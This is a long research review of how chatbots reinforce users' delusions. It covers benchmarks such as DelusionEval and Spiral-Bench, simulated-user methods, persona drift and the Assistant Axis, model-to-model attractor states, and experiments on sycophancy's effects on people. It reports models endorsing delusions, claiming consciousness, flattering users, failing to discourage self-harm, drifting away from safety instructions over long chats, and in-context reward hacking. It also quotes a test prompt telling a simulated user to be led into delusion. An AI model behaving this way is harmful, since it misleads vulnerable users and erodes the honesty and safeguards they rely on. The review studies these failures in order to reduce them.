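Most of GPT-5.4's delusional behavior was talk of awakening and similar ideas. It endorsed a delusion in about one in 80 replies, whereas the original chatbots had done so most of the time after the same messages. A chatbot could therefore avoid agreeing with these users, even after a run of earlier replies that agreed with them.

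Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o but endorsed delusions half as often. A model can also score low on harmful behavior because it rarely shows any of the measured behaviors, including helpful ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it also rarely discouraged self-harm. GPT-5.1's labels agree only moderately with human ones (a kappa of about 0.51), so small gaps between models mean little.

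Moore and colleagues also examined the reasoning a larger Qwen model writes before it replies. The model often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. One user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception." The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be "alive" within the story, and then told the user that this was the mission it was born for. If the user meant the plan literally, a distinction between story and fact that appeared only in the model's private reasoning did not help them.

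### Why the original replies look so much worse

GPT-4o's rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when it answered the same messages again, even though it had written at least 64% of the original replies. The drop is probably due mainly to how Moore and colleagues chose the histories. For each behavior, they started with passages in which the original chatbot had shown it unusually often, then kept those that showed it clearly.

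Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random. A researcher divides its chats into runs of ten replies and keeps only the runs with eight or more endorsements, about one in eighteen. In those runs, 82% of replies endorse a delusion. If the chatbot answers the same messages again, its endorsement rate returns to 50%, although the chatbot has not changed.

Selection may not explain the whole drop. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, without ChatGPT's hidden instructions or saved memory, and any of these differences could have made the original replies worse. Moore and colleagues say the test may therefore underestimate delusional behavior in some real products.

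The choice of histories also makes the model comparison a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the test consists largely of situations that GPT-4o had handled badly. A test built from Claude's worst replies might make Claude look worse. OpenAI's own mental health tests have the same problem. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The gap of 34.7 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 may therefore be somewhat too large. But it is unlikely to disappear, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 27.7 to 41.6 and leaving out any one participant hardly changes the gap.

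### Adding earlier messages

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation preceding each history. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Delusional behavior also became more common. After adjusting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior, they found that with each 100 extra messages, the rate of delusional behavior rose by about 4 percentage points and the rate of discouraging harm fell by about 4 points.

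The 41.1% self-harm figure comes only from conversations with at least 350 earlier messages available to add, while the 30.0% figure also includes shorter ones. People who write that much may differ from the rest, and only six participants supplied these histories. Not every message in them mentions suicide, so some of the "failures" may be ordinary replies to ordinary messages. Still, the increase is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safety training can weaken in long exchanges, and a test limited to 20 messages probably makes GPT-5.4 look safer than it would be after weeks of conversation.

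### The user who never gets to answer

A replay test can't show how the user would have responded to different replies. If the original chatbot had questioned the user's theory on the first day, the user might have dropped it, argued, or gone to another chatbot, and the later messages might not exist. A good reply to the hundredth message therefore doesn't prove that the model would have prevented the escalation, and a model that replies badly might never have reached that point, because its earlier replies would have led the conversation elsewhere.

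People respond differently to different replies. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined ordinary ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who wrote back, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Some of that difference may come from the topics, since the challenges were not assigned at random. The figures also suggest that most people don't resist a correction, although someone who has spent three weeks on a theory might.

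To study how a conversation continues after a chatbot's reply is changed, researchers need a user who can respond to the new reply. They can't ethically expose people who are becoming manic to a flattering chatbot, so they use a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user's instructions stay the same, but its messages depend on what the chatbot says. Once two chatbots have given different first replies, the simulated user writes different second messages, and the conversations increasingly diverge.

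### Spiral-Bench and the audit of ChatGPT

Sam Paech, an AI researcher, released Spiral-Bench in August 2025. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains that each tested model has 30 conversations with Kimi K2, an open model that plays a trusting "seeker," with 20 messages from each side per conversation. The Decoder reported that the first safety scores ranged from over 86 for OpenAI's o3 to 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

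Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used 14 of Paech's opening messages to check whether such scores apply to the product people use. Most tests reach a model through its API, a connection meant for other programs. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the ordinary ChatGPT interface, where research assistants pasted in each of Kimi K2's messages. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back. They scored each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several.

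| Model and connection | Harmful behavior per reply | Protective behavior per reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat interface | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat interface | 2.26 | 3.22 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |

In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as ChatGPT-5. This difference supports the DelusionEval result and avoids its main weakness, because Paech wrote these opening messages for a test rather than picking them from GPT-4o's failures. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

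A test of opening replies would have missed most of the difference between the two models. They reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns and differed more in the second half of the conversation. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on.

Whether a model was used through the API or the chat interface mattered almost as much as which model it was. ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better. DelusionEval ran without the chat products' instructions, so it is hard to know whether a given model would behave better or worse for its users than it did in the test. Anthropic reports a similar effect for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than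 earlier Claude models until the company updated the instructions used on claude.ai.

Results can also become outdated quickly. In August 2025, Spiral-Bench found about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior in the API version of ChatGPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint with the same opening messages in early October, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar margin. The scores for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, so the reversal most likely happened because OpenAI changed the model behind the endpoint, rather than because the two teams ran the test differently.

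The newest models tested in DelusionEval, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors now. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use. Anthropic found mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. These results are weak evidence about delusional spirals because they cover many kinds of harmful requests, and a model can get better at refusing to help with an attack without getting better at telling someone that their theory is wrong.

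### Changing the user

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, compared different simulated users talking to the same models. They took the posting histories of 1,166 Reddit users who had written at least 100 posts in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. A comparison group came from forums on subjects like cooking and physics. They simulated each person by giving a small OpenAI model five of that person's posts and having it write messages in the same style. The simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models.

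A classifier gave each of the simulated user's messages a delusion score from 0 to 1, based on how closely it resembled posts from the first set of forums. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn for users modeled on the delusion-related histories and fell by 0.013 per turn for the comparison group. The pattern was almost the same with the other two models.

Shimgekar and colleagues then added the user's latest score to the chatbot's prompt and told it to respond accordingly. For the delusion-related group with GPT-5, the score now fell by 0.019 per turn. This change needs no retraining. But a prompt that mentions a "delusion score" also indicates that the user may be delusional, and that alone might have caused the decline. Giving every user the same made-up score would show whether the actual scores contribute to the effect.

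The score is a rough measure, because a message can score highly for its subject even if its writer believes nothing untrue. Feeling detached from one's body is distressing but isn't a false belief, and one of the forums was about excessive daydreaming.

### Do simulated users escalate because they were told to?

In Spiral-Bench, Kimi K2 plays the user. Its instructions, which Kirgis and colleagues reprint, tell it to be very trusting and to "allow yourself to be led into delusional thinking," though not to be the main instigator. It must never end the conversation, and must restart it if it stalls. These instructions therefore determine in advance who keeps the conversation going, and largely who may introduce the delusion. If the simulated user becomes more convinced, Kimi K2 is following its instructions, which is little evidence of how people behave.

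In one conversation, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help, and the user agreed to call a crisis line. The user then kept chatting as it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. A real person would probably have stopped chatting, but the simulated user wasn't allowed to end the conversation.

Other tests build escalation into the simulated user's instructions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives the simulated user new instructions about its distress for each phase of a 16-turn conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user an adversarial goal. In ImpactBench's 48,540 six-turn conversations, ten models avoided the harm being tested in only 53.1% of evaluations. That is a poor result, but it measures how models respond to deliberate pressure, so it doesn't show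 how often ordinary conversations are harmful.

These tests can still compare chatbots, even though their setup is artificial. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 faced the same gullible seeker, and one of them led it much further astray. But the tests can't show how often real conversations escalate or why.

Shimgekar and colleagues told their simulated users only to imitate a person's style, never to escalate. This makes the rise more interesting, but the model playing the user was given the same five posts before every message, so its messages may simply have drifted toward them. In the two sample conversations from the main experiment, the delusion-related user's score rose from 0.42 to 0.90 after 17 messages, while the comparison user's fell from 0.45 to 0.26 after the same number. This pattern would be expected if each simulated user gradually came to sound like its own forum, whatever the chatbot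 replied.

The experiment with the added score suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Those simulated users also had delusion-related posts to imitate, but their scores fell when the chatbot became more cautious. In one sample, the user describes an imaginary café that has begun to feel like a memory. The ordinary chatbot agrees that it "truly sounds like memory rather than fantasy," and the café seems more real to the user with each message. The cautious chatbot explains that familiar thoughts can start to feel like memories, and the café comes to seem less real. The chatbot's replies clearly influenced the simulated user, but it is unclear whether they would influence a person as easily.

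The rise with GPT-5 also depends on matching. The main analysis matches people in the two groups who had similar posting habits and language. Without matching, the slope for the delusion-related group was −0.001 instead of +0.021. By the paper's counts, matching removed nobody from that group, so it is hard to see why the slope changed so much. Adding the score to the prompt still lowered the slope for all three models in the unmatched analysis, so this finding is more robust. Shimgekar and colleagues call the conversations stress tests and warn that the prompts, or two language models reinforcing each other, may have produced some of the pattern.

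Simulated users can also be too sensible. Huang had language models write the next message in real conversations and compared it with what the person wrote. One simulated user, based on a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time whether the chatbot had challenged its position or endorsed it, and mostly reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a mistaken claim, this simulated user disputed it 58% of the time, against 12% for real users, so it often corrected the belief it was meant to hold. A test using such a user could easily miss a delusional spiral, because the simulated user would reject the delusion. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to being challenged more like real users, so researchers need to check each simulated user against real people before relying on it.

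### Why the effects of model and user don't add up

How harmful a chatbot appears in a test depends partly on the user it is talking to. In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with his simulated users, although it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench. *AI Craziness Notes*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Hua simulated people with mental problems or in real danger, while Spiral-Bench simulates a would-be internet crackpot. ChatGPT-4o showed a similar split in the audit. In the chat interface, its harmful behavior outweighed its protective behavior in all five conversations about conspiracies, but in only two of the five that began with signs of mania or psychosis. A chatbot may recognize a crisis but still encourage an eccentric theory that is leading to one.

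This makes it difficult to divide responsibility into shares. Suppose conversations escalate at these invented rates:

| User | Sober chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 5% | 40% |
| Not vulnerable | 1% | 2% |

If a researcher gives the vulnerable users a sober chatbot and the escalation rate falls from 40% to 5%, they could attribute 35 of the 40 percentage points to the chatbot. If another researcher keeps the flattering chatbot but replaces the vulnerable users with other people, and the rate falls to 2%, they could attribute 38 points to the users. Both measurements are correct, but they add up to more than 40 points because most of the escalation requires both a vulnerable user and a flattering chatbot. DelusionEval and the ChatGPT audit can therefore show that the model has a large effect on the replies, but they don't show that the user has a small effect.

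## How earlier conversation changes a model's next reply

A model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed during a conversation. If a chatbot describes a theory as doubtful on Monday and as a breakthrough on Friday, and its developer hasn't changed it in between, the difference must come from the text in its context or from chance. Researchers call a gradual change like this "drift". Users cause some drift, but a model may also drift in much the same way with any user.

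### Framing, consistency and role-play

Models pick up a user's framing quickly, even when it is irrelevant. Augustin and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o completing "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver." They also cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations in which GPT-4o adapted its language to the user's mostly at the first message, while users adapted theirs to the model's gradually.

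Copying someone's style is harmless in itself, but *Lost in Delusion* tests for safety failures. It compares conversations in which a simulated user's distress escalates in the same way, with and without a delusion. Every model's rate of safety failures stayed below 6% without the delusion, but two small open models largely stopped intervening when it was present. When distress was mild, however, the models as a group intervened more often if the user was also delusional, so the same framing can make one model less likely to intervene and another more likely.

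A model may also repeat its own earlier behavior. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gave models series of similar quiz questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Three open models behaved sycophantically 25% of the time right after a sycophantic reply and 11% otherwise. The questions could explain some of that gap, since several hard ones in a row would produce several bad answers in a row. When the researchers compared one Llama model's answers to the same question after different previous replies, a gap of about 13 percentage points remained.

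This carryover varies in strength. When the user's suggestion was wrong, the gap was about 5 points for GPT-5 and absent for Claude Opus 4.5, although both models showed larger gaps when the suggestion was right. The carryover also mostly disappeared when the questions switched between unrelated topics. Delusional spirals tend to stay on one topic, which is where carryover is strongest.

Role-play can turn into assertion without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be conscious, and it begins its reply with "In this story." Fifty messages later, that phrase has disappeared, and most of the context consists of plain first-person claims to be conscious. A model that continues this text will probably make the same claim again. Augustin and colleagues quote a description of users who "deliberately or unwittingly" coax a chatbot into a role its designers never intended,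 so the user may not have noticed the change.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this kind of slide inside three open models in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then took the model's average activations when it behaved normally and subtracted the average across characters. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, let them measure how close any reply was to the model's usual persona.

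Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose that resembles the spiral talk Reddit users posted. This may partly explain why users who didn't know each other got such similar replies, though most of them were using models other than these three.

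The models also moved along the axis without that push. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The replies furthest from the assistant end tended to come right after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

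Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position from the content of the user message it answered. The message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on its previous position.

The first figure probably overstates the influence of any single message. Therapy-like conversations ended up much further from the assistant end than coding ones, so a formula could predict position fairly well from the topic alone. The simulated user was also responding to the model, so the model's earlier replies may have caused some of the user's apparent influence. A better test would change only the latest message.

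One of their examples suggests that ordinary messages can undo drift. After a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, it answered a series of unethical requests. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, which moved the model back toward the assistant end. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time.

Across characters, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies on the next turn (0.39–0.52). But distance doesn't always mean harm. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

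To test whether preventing the drift would improve the replies, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum allowed position. Positions below τ are raised to τ, and the rest stay the same. Enforcing this minimum cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without reducing scores on four tests of ability.

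They also replayed a conversation in which a simulated user thought they were discovering a new kind of mind and mentioned that their family was worried. The unaltered Qwen had told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the limit in place, it answered the same messages with appropriate caution, so the user's words can't fully explain the original reply. This is one conversation with a simulated user, and none of the three models was among the most capable, so the method might work less well in a commercial chatbot.

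### Argument and exposure

Arguing with a model can also change its stated position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. GPT-5 did so 72.7% of the time when the other model was told to persuade it by supplying information.

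Models changed their answers less often when nobody was arguing with them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own research, it changed only 1.7%. The debates and the reading used different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, but it suggests that pressure matters a good deal.

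Geng and colleagues also tested the models' actions, for example by having them choose between tools that implied different positions. After a debate, GPT-5's choices changed 40.6% of the time. Under persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. Testing only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss some of the drift.

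Some answers would presumably have changed by chance if the researchers had asked the same question twice without a debate. A changed answer to a moral dilemma also isn't necessarily worse, since a good argument should sometimes change the answer. Still, the debates show a limit to self-consistency, because GPT-5 often changed its position after defending it for ten rounds.

### Drift with no human present

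If a conversation escalates with no person taking part, a person can't be driving it. In an Anthropic test, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely with each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that in more than 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic calls the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes the company as saying that models also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests, even though those tests gave them specific tasks or roles.

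In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares the process to a game of Chinese whispers. According to Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, his explanation is that a slight inclination, such as Claude's toward being nice, grows as each copy of Claude responds to the other.

A slight tendency to escalate can compound quickly. If each message is 10% more intense than the one before, the conversation becomes about 17 times as intense after 30 messages (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). If only the chatbot escalates and the user matches its intensity, the conversation still becomes about four times as intense (1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2). If the user instead makes each message 10% less intense than the chatbot's last one, the conversation ends slightly calmer than it began ((1.1 × 0.9)¹⁵ ≈ 0.86). Nobody can measure intensity this neatly, but the example shows how a chatbot could escalate a conversation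 with a user who merely goes along with it, and how a mildly skeptical user could prevent this.

The Claude conversations show that a model can both introduce a theme and escalate it, but each copy was talking to an unusually agreeable partner, so a model might not do the same with an ordinary person. The theme also depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes later Anthropic tests with 200 conversations per model and varied opening instructions. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), but Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself.

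Ko and Geiping found similar differences between companies' models. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with another model. Copies of the same model settled into a characteristic way of talking, even when given neutral roles instead of opposing ones. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku's partners adopted its manner more than it adopted theirs, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

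Drift can also weaken a user's instructions. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models instructed to be cold became warmer and more humanlike over 100 turns, moving back toward their defaults. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a likely reason, attention decay, in which an instruction at the start of a conversation has less influence as the conversation grows. One study found significant drift within eight rounds. A company's safety instructions could weaken in the same way, so a user might get past them just by continuing to talk.

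### In-context reward hacking

Pan and colleagues described an earlier version of such a loop in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. In their example, a model writes social media posts to get more engagement. Its earlier posts go back into its context, and it makes the next ones more provocative. Engagement and toxicity both rise, although nobody asked for toxic posts and the model's weights never change.

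*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found a related problem in a loop between two models. One wrote a text, the other scored it and suggested improvements, and the first tried again. Over repeated rounds, the scores diverged from human ratings. Pan and colleagues had studied harmful side effects, whereas this paper examined only this divergence.

Both experiments gave the model an explicit goal or a stream of feedback. Most people chatting about a theory of physics provide neither, though a user's delight may sometimes act as a score, with the chatbot writing whatever increases it. The later work on carryover and on models talking to themselves is more relevant to delusional spirals because it found persistence and escalation without any score to raise.

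### Does context determine the reply?

Some clinical writers treat drift as unavoidable. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) write that a model is "mathematically tethered to the reality defined by the immediate context." They argue that as delusional messages fill the context, the model's probabilities shift to match. They therefore consider the feedback loop a structural weakness of current chatbots rather than a malfunction.

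Tong and colleagues are right that the context shifts the probabilities of a model's possible replies. But the reply also depends on the model's weights, and training can teach a model to treat a delusional story as a reason for caution. They recommend training future models to recognize and disrupt delusions, which would be pointless if the context alone determined the reply.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested the effect of earlier conversation by giving five models the same history. A researcher had played Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, had claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee collect evidence. The five models received none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, with the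 chatbot's messages presented as their own. They then answered a set of worrying messages from Lee.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall, and their replies tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly as it grew. They often used the relationship with Lee to do so, and took responsibility for the earlier replies so that the change wouldn't feel like a betrayal. Nicholls and colleagues contrast treating the history as "a worldview to inherit" with treating it as "evidence to evaluate."

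An OpenAI model wrote Anima's messages, and a later OpenAI model changed course after receiving them as its own. Although it comes from a single invented conversation, this result is strong evidence against the idea that a model is bound by what it has already said. It shows that a developer can weaken a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) let each model build up its own conversation history. They sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and isolated user who gradually becomes psychotic. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a mental health problem.

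| Model | First day it did so | Days it advised using the chatbot less or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

The user's messages were identical, so these differences come from the models or, because each model had only one conversation, partly from chance. Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, were at opposite ends of the range. An earlier reaction isn't always better, and Sterna and colleagues consider Haiku 4.5's premature. Even the models that never recognized the problem responded to the user's decline by offering more emotional support.

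### Easily moved and still persistent

Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, so its earlier replies should hardly matter. This seems to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' estimate from real logs that a chatbot's replies have a lasting influence on what it says later.

A chatbot that is easily influenced by the user's last message can still be what keeps an idea going, because that message is often a response to something the chatbot said. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that they are a pioneer, and the user writes back, "What should a pioneer do next?" The chatbot is now responding to its own idea, but an investigator who looked only at the latest exchange would conclude that the user was leading.

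The Assistant Axis also measures the model's persona, and a model can sustain a user's delusion without leaving its usual persona. Requests for checklists and other limited tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. The chatbot that tabulated the street lamp's outages would probably have scored as normal, even though its tables gave the man a reason to continue. Limiting persona drift might have prevented the chatbot's claim about his date of birth, but to stop the delusion on the first night, it would have had to question the reason for keeping a log.

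## Experiments on how agreement changes people

Simulated users can only imitate being persuaded. In chat logs, a chatbot can look as if it influenced a user when both were just responding to the same topic, or when the user changed because of a week without sleep. Experiments that randomly assign real people to an agreeable chatbot or a comparison group avoid both problems. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the chatbot.

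Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional. Delusions resist contrary evidence, so telling participants afterward that the chatbot had flattered them on purpose might not undo the harm. Experiments therefore measure milder effects, such as how sure people are that they were right in a quarrel, how extreme their political views are, or whether they settle on the wrong answer to a puzzle. Belief in AI consciousness is a closer substitute for delusion, since Mehta and colleagues note that many of the delusions in the donated logs concerned chatbot sentience.

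### Quarrels and politics

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They chose fairly minor conflicts and explained the manipulation to participants afterward.

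On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 2.07 and 1.34 points, perhaps because people hold views about imagined situations less firmly.

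The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, but the other version was unrealistic because it condemned them. The one-point gap could therefore mean that agreement made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but the result suggests that criticism produced a good part of the gap they found.

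That would still count against one argument for the echo account, which is that the same person might have ended up in the same place with a chatbot that disagreed. In these quarrels, people who faced disagreement ended up less sure of themselves.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of agreement and disagreement. In the first of its three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), one group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with one told to question those views, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

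*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people who got validation became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while people who met disagreement became 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary political chats, but it is weaker evidence about delusions, because a model can be balanced on gun control and still praise a user's new theory of physics.

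The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, a small step toward grandiosity. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant increase in such self-ratings after people talked to a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks.

### Praise or one-sided evidence

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested whether people became more extreme because the chatbot praised them or because it gave them one-sided facts. When the chatbots offered facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots offered only validation or disagreement, the two groups showed no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

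An experiment by Batista and Griffiths supports the same conclusion. They showed 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out its rule. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but a typical wrong guess is that they go up by two. After each guess, GPT-5.1 gave another sequence that fit the actual rule, and people could revise their guess over three rounds. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences.

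| Chatbot's instructions | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Give sequences that contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the person enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Give sequences that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further guidance | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence by a similar amount. Telling a chatbot to praise people did not make the results worse. If delusional spirals work similarly, the supporting details that ChatGPT invented for Allan Brooks may have done more to convince him than its compliments, and a developer who removed only the compliments would leave most of the problem in place. However, the puzzle is a very simple case, because people don't care much about the rule and one good counterexample can refute a wrong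 guess.

### When sycophantic advice moderates people

The best evidence that sycophancy can be harmless comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,500 people decision tasks, such as choosing how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person completed ten of the thirty tasks. They said which way they were leaning and then were randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none at all before deciding.

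The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but they ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot.

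Opposing arguments are probably part of the explanation. There were 63% more arguments in favor than against, but about 38% of the total were still against, and people's choices converged more when the share of opposing arguments was higher. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. But Brooks got almost constant agreement. A chatbot that flatters its user may do little harm if it also mentions the main objections. If it leaves them out, it is closer to the chatbot that misleads the ideal reasoner in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

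### What repetition adds

People can gradually absorb a bias from an AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer, which was "sad" 65% of the time, although only half of the groups were sad. The share of "sad" answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People paired with other humans showed no such increase.

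People were also more likely to change their answers when they believed the disagreement came from an AI. They did so 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but 17% of the time when the researchers described the same AI as a human. In another experiment, people who estimated the movement of dots underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. Users' accounts of a delusional episode may therefore understate the chatbot's role.

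In the study's feedback loop, one group's slightly biased answers trained the AI, which amplified the bias and passed it on to a different group. The AI did not adapt to the person using it, and it changed people's answers by disagreeing with them. The study is therefore better evidence about chatbots that introduce an idea than about chatbots that agree with the user's idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to ordinary chatbot use by following 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns about personal matters, often involving something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and they did not become more certain over the three weeks. But they reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

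The clearer changes were in how participants related to other people. The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although it spent about as much time with others. It was also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. In a separate test with 592 people, one sycophantic conversation led people to expect that being understood by a friend or relative would take more effort. These effects are small, but they are relevant to escalation because friends and relatives can question a delusion only if they hear about it.

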